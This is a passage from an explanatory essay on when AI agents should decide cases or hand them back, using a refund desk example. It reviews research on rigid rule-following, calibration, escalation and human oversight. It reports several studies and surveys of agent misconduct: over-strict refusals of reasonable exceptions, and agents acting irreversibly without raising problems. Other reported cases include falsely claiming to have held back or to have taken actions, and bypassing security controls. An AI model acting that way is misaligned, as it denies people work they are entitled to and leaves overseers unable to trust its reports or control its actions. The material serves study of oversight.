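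In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) tested similar decisions on 303 people and 13 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In one scenario, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. About 73% of people would process the return, but the models nearly always refused. In another, a friend asks for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. About 92% of people would buy it, but the models typically would not.

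The people also distinguished between small and large breaches of a rule. Most would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, but about 91% refused one 15 miles outside, whereas the models mostly refused both.

Telling the models to apply an ethical theory did not help, and asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly. Reasoning helps substantially when models wrongly default to a familiar answer, which suggests that the errors here have a different cause. Further training on human decisions worked much better than either instruction, especially when it included people's explanations. After training on 50 such examples, OpenAI's models made more human-like decisions even in unrelated scenarios. If so few examples are enough, the models could probably already make exceptions but did not do so by default.

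#### Do models understand what a rule is for?

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) provide further evidence of that ability in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. They asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule in cases where its wording and its purpose conflict. In one case, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noise. A blind customer who brings a well-trained guide dog violates the wording of the rule but not its purpose, while a customer who brings a badly behaved pet monkey does the opposite.

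Both people and models considered wording and purpose. To rule out memorisation, Nunes and colleagues wrote new scenarios that were not online when the models were trained. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new scenarios, which the researchers had not expected, and all four models tested on them shifted the same way. In a later experiment, more reasoning made no detectable difference for most models.

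The new scenarios closely resembled the old ones, with a squawking parrot in place of the monkey, so they test word-for-word memory better than they test how models handle an unfamiliar rule. Nunes and colleagues also asked a different question from DiSorbo and colleagues, and a model can recognise that the guide dog is within the spirit of the rule but still turn it away when told to enforce the policy. Together, the studies suggest that the strict refusals come more from a default about when to depart from rules than from a failure to understand them.

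The person or company an agent acts for may also want it to be strict. In the shirt scenario, a refusal is an error only if the shop would have wanted to pay. The people in that scenario weren't spending their own money, and a company that receives many false damage claims might prefer an agent that never makes exceptions.

#### A judge that follows precedent

The same difficulty affects the best-known experiment on AI and legal judgment. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

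*The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reports that precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not. Judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried to make the model act more like a judge, for example by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

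The experiment measures how far the model differs from judges, not how often it is wrong. If experienced judges are better than students, the model's resemblance to students is a weakness. But many people would say a court should ignore whether a defendant is likeable, and on that view GPT-4o did better than the judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a 2026 lecture by Posner, describes another experiment on which state's or country's law applies to a dispute. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error.

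Posner's explanation is that models learn the "official story" of law, the reasons judges publish, but not the other considerations that influence them. A shop's written policy can be incomplete in the same way. Its clerks may have made exceptions for bereaved customers for years without anyone adding this to the policy.

Telling an agent to be fair may not solve the problem. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three models with lay people and legal professionals in six experiments, covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, while people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict a judge's decision made them somewhat less rigid, though still much more rigid than people. At the refund desk, an agent told only to be fair might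 pay the sister, but it might also pay customers who missed the deadline and have a sad story.

#### What a written rule omits

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* that companies tend to write down when an action is right and leave out the cases where it went wrong. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not test it with an experiment. If a shop's rule is to refund buyers who have the right card, every other request falls into one category, "condition not met". The shop would want to pay some of these requests and learn more about others before deciding. An agent that sees only whether the condition is met has to treat them all alike.

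Li and Zhao recommend that the company compare a case where the rule worked with one where it failed and identify what changed, rather than give a vague instruction such as "use judgment". In the coffee machine example, the buyer can no longer present a card. The shop can then decide what other evidence it will accept.

Even a long run of requests without a new gap in the policy can't prove that none remain. If T requests in a row reveal no new gap, Li and Zhao's formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/T), with 95% confidence, for the chance that the next request reveals one. After a day of 1,000 requests without a new gap, the limit is 0.3%, so up to about three requests a day could still reveal one. The formula assumes that requests are independent, the mix of requests stays the same and staff report every gap they find. If staff stop reporting problems, the policy will look complete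 even if it isn't.

If this explanation is right, agents should do well on complicated requests as long as the rules are explicit. The near-perfect results under explicit rules in the benchmark DelegationBench are consistent with this. A more capable model should also not fix the remaining errors by itself. It may guess the shop's wishes more accurately, but only where the shop has decided what it wants.

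### Facts that no reasoning can supply

The shop could add a clause letting gift recipients claim store credit if the buyer has died. The rule would then be clear, but the agent would still have to establish whether the brother is dead, whether the woman is his sister, and whether he gave her the machine or she found the parcel on a doorstep.

An agent can't reason its way to the right decision if honest and dishonest emails look the same. Suppose 100 people email to request a payment, all with identical evidence, and 80 of them are honest. An agent that pays them all is right 80% of the time. No agent can do better without more information, however capable its model is. In the bound on distribution shift, this unavoidable 20% error rate is part of λ.

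The agent can raise the limit by finding another fact. For example, the order may include a gift message addressed to the sister, or she may be able to send a copy of the death certificate. These checks take time and can upset an honest customer, so the shop has to decide how much proof to require for a $120 refund.

Sometimes the company has the relevant fact but the agent can't access it. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Avelino and colleagues, 2026) describes company knowledge as scattered across software systems, documents written for people and the unwritten expertise of employees. If the brother's widow phoned last week and a clerk promised her the refund, the agent may have no record of the call and pay a second time. Utah's prescription agent has a similar limitation because it relies on pharmacy records.

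Missing facts and incomplete rules can lead to the same wrong decision, but the remedies differ. To handle the sister's original request, the agent needs both more information about the brother, to determine whether he has died, and a better policy, to determine whether the shop wants to make an exception.

### Is novelty itself the obstacle?

Novelty alone doesn't seem to explain why AI fails on unusual cases, because AI has recently proved new results in mathematics. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had that month released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question specialists had been unable to settle since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The models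 had no earlier proof to memorise, and the problem was by any ordinary standard more novel, and far harder, than handling a refund for a dead man's gift.

Mathematics has two advantages that many delegated decisions lack. A failed proof does no harm, so a model can try as many times as its developer will pay for. An exact check can also identify the attempt that worked. Both companies supplied versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

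Checking the answers matters more than the number of attempts. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer on an unusual case and otherwise gives the familiar wrong one. Over 11 independent attempts, it has a 99.6% chance of being right at least once, and a perfect check would identify the right answer. The refund desk has no such check. It could take the majority answer, but that would be right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt, because the familiar wrong answer is more likely on each attempt and so usually wins the vote.

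Attempts and checks don't explain everything, though. In Epoch AI's research test, GPT-5.6 Sol could also try many techniques and measure the results, but it fell far short of the human method. The test's feedback was noisier than a proof checker's, and each attempt was expensive. The result is consistent with exact checks being important, but it also shows that a model can fail even with a clear goal and many attempts. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the best models win the games by trial and error.

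Mathematics also avoids two of the problems at the refund desk. The statement of VP ≠ VNP contains everything the answer depends on, so no facts are missing. Its terms have exact definitions, so nobody has to ask what the author would have wanted in an unforeseen case. The shop could write its refund policy in an equally formal language and have a computer check each decision against it. This would catch an agent that misapplied the policy, but the sister's refund would fail the check because the policy itself is wrong.

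The proofs are weak evidence of how often AI succeeds on new problems. A published proof doesn't show how many other problems the model failed to solve, and a company can use far more computing power on a famous question than a shop would use to decide on a $120 refund.

Where an agent could in principle work out the right answer, much of the contrast is probably explained by whether it can easily make many attempts and check each one exactly. This helps a model overcome scarce examples and misleading resemblances. It can't explain the rest of the contrast, because some unusual requests don't yet have an answer, and others have one that depends on facts the agent lacks. Business decisions also vary in this way. An agent matching 20 deliveries to an invoice can check the total, so it could safely try several methods even if the supplier's format were new. In the coffee machine case, the agent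 could draft a hundred replies before sending one, but nothing in the order record or the policy would show which one the shop would have wanted.

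## Can an agent tell which cases to hand back?

The agent can pass the sister's email to a clerk instead of deciding the coffee machine request itself. But escalation takes staff time, and an agent that did it constantly would save the shop very little. For each request, the agent therefore has to judge how likely it is to be wrong and whether that risk justifies taking up a clerk's time.

### When is it worth asking?

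Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $100 on average, and a clerk's time costs $5 per request. If the agent has a probability p of being right, deciding the request itself has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $100. Asking costs $5, assuming for now that the clerk always gets it right. The agent should therefore act only if

(1 − p) × $100 < $5

which means that p has to be above 95%. More generally, if an error costs L and asking costs c, the agent should act only if p > 1 − c/L.

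*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best way for a pattern recognition system to reject inputs it is unsure about, which engineers call Chow's rule. Under this rule, the confidence an agent needs before acting rises with the cost of a mistake. If handing a case back costs $5, the agent needs 87.5% confidence to act when a mistake would cost $40, and 99.75% when it would cost $2,000.

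Under this rule, the agent would have correctly decided many of the requests it hands back. If it escalates ten requests with 90% confidence in each, it would probably have got nine of them right. An escalation that later looks unnecessary may therefore have been sensible at the time. This may be true of some of the escalations that physicians in Utah judged overly cautious.

With these costs, the refund desk has three simple options:

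| Arrangement | Errors per day | Cost of errors | Cost of asking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides everything | 58 | $5,800 | $0 | $5,800 |
| Clerks decide everything | 0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| The agent decides routine requests, clerks decide unusual ones | 18 | $1,800 | $500 | $2,300 |

Full delegation costs the shop more than having no agent, while delegating only the routine requests cuts the cost by more than half. The shop gets this saving only if the agent recognises the unusual requests. Suppose the agent reports 97% confidence on them but is right only 60% of the time. It estimates that acting costs $3 per request, which is less than the $5 for asking, so it acts. Acting really costs $40 per request, or $4,000 a day, compared with $500 a day for asking.

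The agent's confidence doesn't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system only needs to determine which side of the threshold a case is on. The agent can report 97% confidence instead of 99% on a routine request without changing the outcome, but if it reports 97% when it should report 60%, it will decide a request that it should hand back.

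### The trade-off between errors and coverage

A shop may not be able to put a price on an error, particularly if the main damage is to its reputation. It could instead set a maximum error rate and let the agent decide as many requests as possible within it. Or it could hand back as many requests as its clerks have time for and minimise the errors among the rest. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, differing only in the threshold. The system decides cases whose expected error is below the threshold and hands back those above it.

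An error-coverage curve, which researchers usually call a risk-coverage curve, shows the shop its options. To draw one, the shop sorts past requests from the agent's most confident decision to its least confident. It then calculates the error rate for the most confident 10%, the most confident 20% and so on up to 100%. At full coverage, the refund desk's error rate is 5.8%. How far the rate falls at 90% coverage depends on which 100 requests the agent hands back:

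| Requests handed back | Errors among the other 900 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 unusual ones | 18 | 2.0% |
| 50 unusual and 50 routine | 37 | 4.1% |
| 100 chosen at random | About 52 | 5.8% |

The curve depends only on how the agent's confidence scores rank the requests. An agent that reports 99% on every routine request and 97% on every unusual one is badly overconfident, but the shop could set the threshold at 98% and get the result in the first row. An agent that reports 94.2% on every request is right about its average accuracy, but its scores don't help the shop choose which requests to check.

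Calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) is separate from discrimination (how well confidence separates successes from failures). Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. A business can make up for poor calibration by moving the threshold for handing cases back, if it has checked enough past decisions to know where to put it, but this can't make up for poor discrimination.

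The way a model's confidence is measured can greatly affect how many questions it can answer within a set error limit. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two methods on a small model, Qwen-7B, using a set of science questions. One took the average probability the model had given to the words in its answer, and the other asked the model to check the answer. With an error limit of 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions under the first method and 46.3% under the second. Self-checking helped much less on a test of common misconceptions, and for some other models it was worse than the first method at ranking answers by how likely they were to be correct.

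### Do agents know when they are likely to be wrong?

Language models tend to be overconfident, especially on difficult questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on the easiest questions, a pattern that psychologists also find in people.

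To vary difficulty without changing the type of question, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also estimated the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers compared these estimates with official life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Reasoning models were better calibrated on this task, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the others.

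Michael and colleagues suggest that confidence falls as cases get harder, but by less than accuracy does. An agent that followed this pattern would be a little too doubtful about the wrong-size jumper and far too sure about the coffee machine. It might still be more confident about the jumper than the coffee machine, in which case the shop could solve the problem by raising the confidence threshold for deciding a case without a person.

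#### Agents reviewing their own work

Tests on longer tasks have found that agents are overconfident and also poor at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

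| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were barely better than chance at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Agents that made estimates from the task alone, before any work had begun, did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that a plausible solution reassures the reviewer. Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates partway through the work. The GPT and Claude agents usually became less confident as they went on, but their confidence fell by almost the same amount whether they later succeeded or failed.

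A standard statistical correction reduced the average gap between GPT's confidence and its accuracy from 42 points to 1. The correction did not change the order of solutions by confidence, so the agent became well calibrated on average but no better at identifying its failures. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered Claude's and Gemini's confidence, especially in failed solutions, but this result is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 tasks.

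Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models are noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination also improved on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA's general-assistant tasks. The airline test is small, but it is more relevant to a refund desk than GAIA is.

#### Training an agent to predict failure

Developers can also train an agent to estimate its chances. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent stated its confidence c that it would eventually complete the task. The outcome Y was 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and part of the agent's reward was

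1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, this reward averages 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)². The agent's choice of c affects only the last term, which is smallest when c equals p, so the agent does best by reporting its true chance of success.

Training reduced the average calibration gap from 42 points to less than 12, without lowering the success rate. The agent mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For a refund desk, knowing which tasks the agent will fail is more useful, because whether to escalate depends mostly on the request. But the study used a small model in a simulation, and the shop would need to know the outcomes of many past requests to train an agent the same way.

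### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

The shop has the fewest past outcomes for new kinds of request, and these are where it most needs the agent to recognise its limits. Confidence training carries over to other subjects to some extent. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems and found that their calibration also improved on science and trivia questions, but it concludes that calibration outside the training domain "remains challenging".

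*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) presents a method whose statistical guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the ones used to set it up. The method still did fairly well without the guarantee. When the language of the questions changed, its average calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own word probabilities. A shop could use such a method on new kinds of request, but it would have to check the results.

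*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) shows how the error-coverage curve can change as cases become less familiar. It trained small language models to find names in financial text, then tested them on text that differed from the training data to varying degrees.

| Test text | Sentences with an error at full coverage | Effect of answering only the most confident cases |
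|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 34.3% | Under 2% at 40% coverage |
| Somewhat different | 58.8% | About 15–25% at low coverage |
| Very different | About 95% | No usefully large group with few errors |

Handing back uncertain cases worked very well on familiar text but failed on the least familiar text. Poor confidence scores only partly explain the failure. The model got 95% of those sentences wrong, so even a perfect confidence ranking could have spared only one in twenty from being handed back. The model has only half a billion parameters, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents.

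If something like this happened after the botched product launch, the shop could hand back every request about the new product. It would need to identify those requests without relying on the agent's confidence, for example by product number or with the program described earlier that learns to tell old cases from new ones.

### Recognising a reason to stop

An agent may also notice a specific problem, such as two records that contradict each other, without estimating any probability. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair, but the second differs in one detail that should make it refuse or ask a question. For example, the instruction may leave out necessary information, a tool may fail, or a serious risk may emerge during the work.

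An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random without reading the task has an expected score of at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but abstained on only 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined.

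The two leading models had the same overall score but different strengths. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for restraint, while Opus 4.7 passed 76.5% and 79.0%. A refund desk would therefore do better with Opus 4.7 if mistakes cost it much more than questions.

Being good at tasks didn't make models better at knowing when to stop. If the two abilities were unrelated, the average model would pass about 48% of pairs (0.806 × 0.591), which is close to the actual average of 45.7%. Agents passed 67% of pairs where they lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% of pairs with conflicting evidence. At the refund desk, an agent might report that it has no access to the payment system, but miss that the receipt and the order record have different dates.

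Liu and colleagues also recorded what agents did when they should have abstained:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Held back and told the user | 59.9% |
| Held back without telling the user | 17.8% |
| Went ahead without raising the problem | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

An agent that holds back without telling anyone does no immediate damage, but at the refund desk the request would go unanswered because no clerk would know about it. Going ahead too early can cause damage that is impossible to repair. Several agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 74% of the failures where the problem emerged during a task, the agent carried on after a tool had already shown it the relevant information.

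AI models generated the tasks in AgentAbstain, and another model graded the agents' replies. Three human reviewers rated 94–98% of the sampled tasks as well designed. The tests are from the first half of 2026, and newer models may do better. Between earlier generations, the rate of correct abstention rose by 22 points for Gemini and 13 for Claude, but fell for the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families as they got better at completing tasks.

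### Asking for permission

An agent may fully understand a case and still need to ask because the decision belongs to someone else. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests this with 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The two kinds of asking are separate responses because a question like "May I delete this file?" requires consent, while "Which of these two files do you mean?" requires information.

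Most of the scenarios form 48 pairs whose members are meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed action is either to move a thumbnail image to the trash or to delete it permanently. Other pairs vary whether the user requested the action, how much is at stake and whether other people will see the result. Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times, and three computer-science students labelled the scenarios for comparison.

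#### What a high agreement score can hide

The models agreed with the students' majority label on 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. Pochampally then wrote a keyword rule that asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks for permission if it contains one of 14 risk words, and otherwise acts. This rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs (19%), while the models' behaviour changed in the intended direction in 46–71% of them.

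Pochampally wrote the rule to show that a system can score well without responding to the features that matter, such as whether a deletion is permanent. Pochampally had seen the scenarios before writing the rule, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

Wording also affected the results. When Pochampally asked the same questions in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act shifted by up to 52.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and by at most 4.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8. A business that tests an agent and then rewrites its instructions could therefore get a very different escalation rate.

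#### Asking less when it has to act

In another test, the models carried out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools instead of judging a proposed action. They could still ask the user a question at any point, but all ten asked less often than they had said they would. The table shows five of the ten models.

| Model | Chose to ask permission when judging | Stopped to ask when acting |
|---|---|---|
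| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model did, but when it had to act, only one model asked less often. A shop that chose its agent by the agreement score would have picked one that almost never asks.

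The cause of the drop is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. In the second, the models had to come up with their own action, and the instructions didn't mention permission. Some models may have chosen a milder action that didn't need approval. Asking too rarely is also different from exceeding a limit the principal has stated.

#### Explicit rules and the benchmark's limits

Three of the models also took a test in which a written policy specified when to ask. They scored 97.3% to 100%, and all six of their mistakes were unnecessary questions. The shop can therefore prevent many failures by stating when it wants to be consulted, for instance whenever the buyer has died. This works only for situations the shop anticipates.

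The students' answers are a weak standard for the ambiguous scenarios. They were unanimous on 79 of the 156, split two to one on 70, and had no majority on the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for whether to act and 0.44 for which of the four responses to choose. When the proposed action went beyond what the user had requested, the models nearly always stopped acting, but about half of the students' votes were for going ahead. Which was right depends on what the particular principal would want.

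One author also invented the scenarios rather than taking them from real use. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs meant to vary only the stakes or reversibility also changed something else. These limits make the scores unreliable for ranking models. They matter less for the effects of wording and of having to act, which are measured by comparing each model with itself.

### Is the clerk more likely to be right?

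Chow's rule, in the form given above, assumes that the clerk never makes a mistake. If the clerk is right with probability q, handing back a request costs $5 + (1 − q) × $100. The agent should then hand it back only if

q − p > c/L

At the refund desk, that means clerks have to be more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the agent. If clerks get 85% of the unusual requests right, handing one back costs $20 on average, compared with $40 if the agent decides it. If clerks get only 60% right, like the agent, handing one back costs $45, so the agent should keep it.

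*Learning with Rejection* studies the simpler version of the problem, in which handing back a case has a fixed cost, such as the cost of transferring a caller to a customer representative. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed a method called learning to defer in 2018, in which a system also learns when the person is likely to do better. It trains on past cases that include both the person's decision and the correct answer.

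Suppose half of the unusual requests are disputes about promotions and the rest are claims about damaged parcels. The agent gets 60% of each type right. Clerks get 95% of the promotion disputes right because they can ask a manager, but only 60% of the damage claims. Handing over a promotion dispute reduces its expected cost from $40 to $10, while handing over a damage claim raises it from $40 to $45. A rule based only on the agent's confidence would treat both types alike, but a system that has learned to defer would hand over only the promotion disputes. Its training could also focus on damage claims, since it would no longer need to be good at promotion disputes. The shop would need enough records with reliable answers to train the system, and might have to retrain it when the staff changed.

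Without such training, an agent may misjudge who should take a case. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) gave agents a task on which their own underlying model was better than an available specialist model. The agents rarely declined the specialist's help, even though on average they overestimated how well they would do. They may have assumed that a specialist must be better, or never compared its answers with their own. Agents might treat a human clerk differently from a specialist model.

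### When people choose what to delegate

In many workplaces, people choose which cases the agent gets before it sees any of them. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) analyses this arrangement mathematically. In its model, the person and the agent each see only some of the facts about a case, and the person delegates a group of cases if the agent would do at least as well on them. The best agent to delegate to may not be the one that is most accurate across all cases.

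Suppose the shop receives 100 requests about delivery times, 60 from trade customers and 40 from private ones. Under their contracts, trade customers always get store credit. Private customers get a full refund if the parcel was late and nothing if it was on time. Half of the parcels in each group were late. Staff can tell which customers have contracts but can't see the courier's records, while the agent can see only those records.

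| Agent's rule | Correct if it decides all 100 | Correct if staff choose what to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Always give store credit | 60 | 80 |
| Refund if late, refuse if on time | 40 | 100 |

Giving everyone credit is the most accurate rule for an agent working alone. But it is wrong for every private customer, so staff would have to guess on those 40 requests and would get about 20 right. The second agent is wrong for every trade customer, but staff can handle those requests themselves and delegate the rest. If staff couldn't tell trade customers from private ones, they would have no way to divide the work, and the first agent would be the better choice. The best delegate therefore depends on which cases the people using it can tell apart. (The example counts decisions as right or wrong, while Greenwood and colleagues measure the size of each error.)

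Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, but they give efficient methods for some common situations, such as when the person or the agent sees only a few relevant facts. They also simulated a simpler approach, in which a designer repeatedly retrains the agent on the cases people choose to give it. This often worked well but didn't always find the best delegate. The simpler approach would fail at the shop if the designer started with the agent that always gives credit. Staff would delegate only the trade customers to that agent, so retraining would never include the private customers, who need a different rule.

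## What happens to the cases that people must review?

The refund desk's clerks have so far had a fixed accuracy, such as 85% on unusual requests. Their real accuracy depends partly on which of three jobs the shop gives them:

- In approving, the agent prepares every action and a clerk confirms it before it happens.
- In watching, the agent acts alone, and a clerk follows its work and interrupts if something looks wrong.
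- In taking over, the agent hands a case back and a clerk decides it.

People often mix these jobs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that how closely they supervise an agent varies with the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they have.

### Approving each action

When a person must approve an agent's actions, nothing happens without their consent, so this looks like the safest arrangement. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

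A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since most commands are harmless. At the refund desk, a perfect reviewer would approve 94.2% of the agent's decisions. But a clerk who approved 97% would reject only 30 a day, so at least 28 of the 58 daily errors would get through.

A better test counts how many dangerous actions people stop. Anthropic ran one before it made "auto mode" the default on most plans in August 2026. In this mode, a program checks the agent's commands in place of the user. The website Hyrax reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the program blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

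Anthropic had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and people protecting their own files might be more careful than testers. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, so fatigue can't be the main explanation. Another cause is that the requests often contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved uninformative requests, such as one to run a script without showing what the script did; some involved both. A clerk who sees only "refund $120" similarly has too little information to judge the request.

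People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), but they still approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%). Among the first 94 participants in the analysis, those who wrote their own permission rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who relied on approval requests. DelegationBench showed that an agent can follow a clear rule about when to ask, but someone has to write a good rule first.

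Asking people about larger units of work may help. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject many of those plans as a matter of taste, but they do seem to read them. The refund desk could ask a clerk to approve a single plan covering every customer with the same faulty charger, instead of 200 separate payments.

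Reviewing more cases can also leave more errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires. In the model, safety is highest when the agent escalates only some of its actions. The same can happen at the refund desk. If clerks decide only the 100 unusual requests and get 85% right, they make 15 errors and the agent makes 18 on the rest, or 33 in total. If the agent instead decides all 1,000 requests and clerks review every decision, catching errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, about 50 of the agent's 58 errors remain.

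### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how Claude Code users move from approving the agent's actions to watching it work as they gain experience. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became the default. A "turn" runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
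| Sessions with fully automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and sometimes to get approval or confirmation (11%).

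Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether those users catch its errors, because nobody counted the turns that should have been interrupted. If the agent went wrong in 10% of turns, an interruption rate of 9% could mean that users caught nearly every error, or that they caught none and interrupted for other reasons. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections. Another 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

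The comparison also has a selection problem, because people who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it early, leaving the more trusting people among experienced users. Anthropic cautions that some of the agent's questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

#### Errors that look like success

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants worked with an agent on tasks that sometimes contained a silent defect, an error with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident anyway, and seeing the previous round's outcome did not correct their confidence. Those who found defects tended to spend longer on the task.

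A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants dealt with 12 of the 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of the 11 that came after one correct task in between. These numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Clearer displays may not be enough to fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

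The most damaging failures may also be the hardest to see. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 describing cases where an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted the failures into 23 types. The most common complaint was that an agent kept running without making progress. Another common one was that an agent reported actions it had never taken. Complaints that an agent took a serious step without asking outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one (276 to 81).

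The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users of agents. The users generally expected the types they rated as more severe, such as bypassing a security control or taking a serious step without permission, to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

These are opinions about written scenarios, not a test of what people detect, and only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice, but someone who has never noticed a type of failure can't report experiencing it. Memory is also unreliable. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 participants mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

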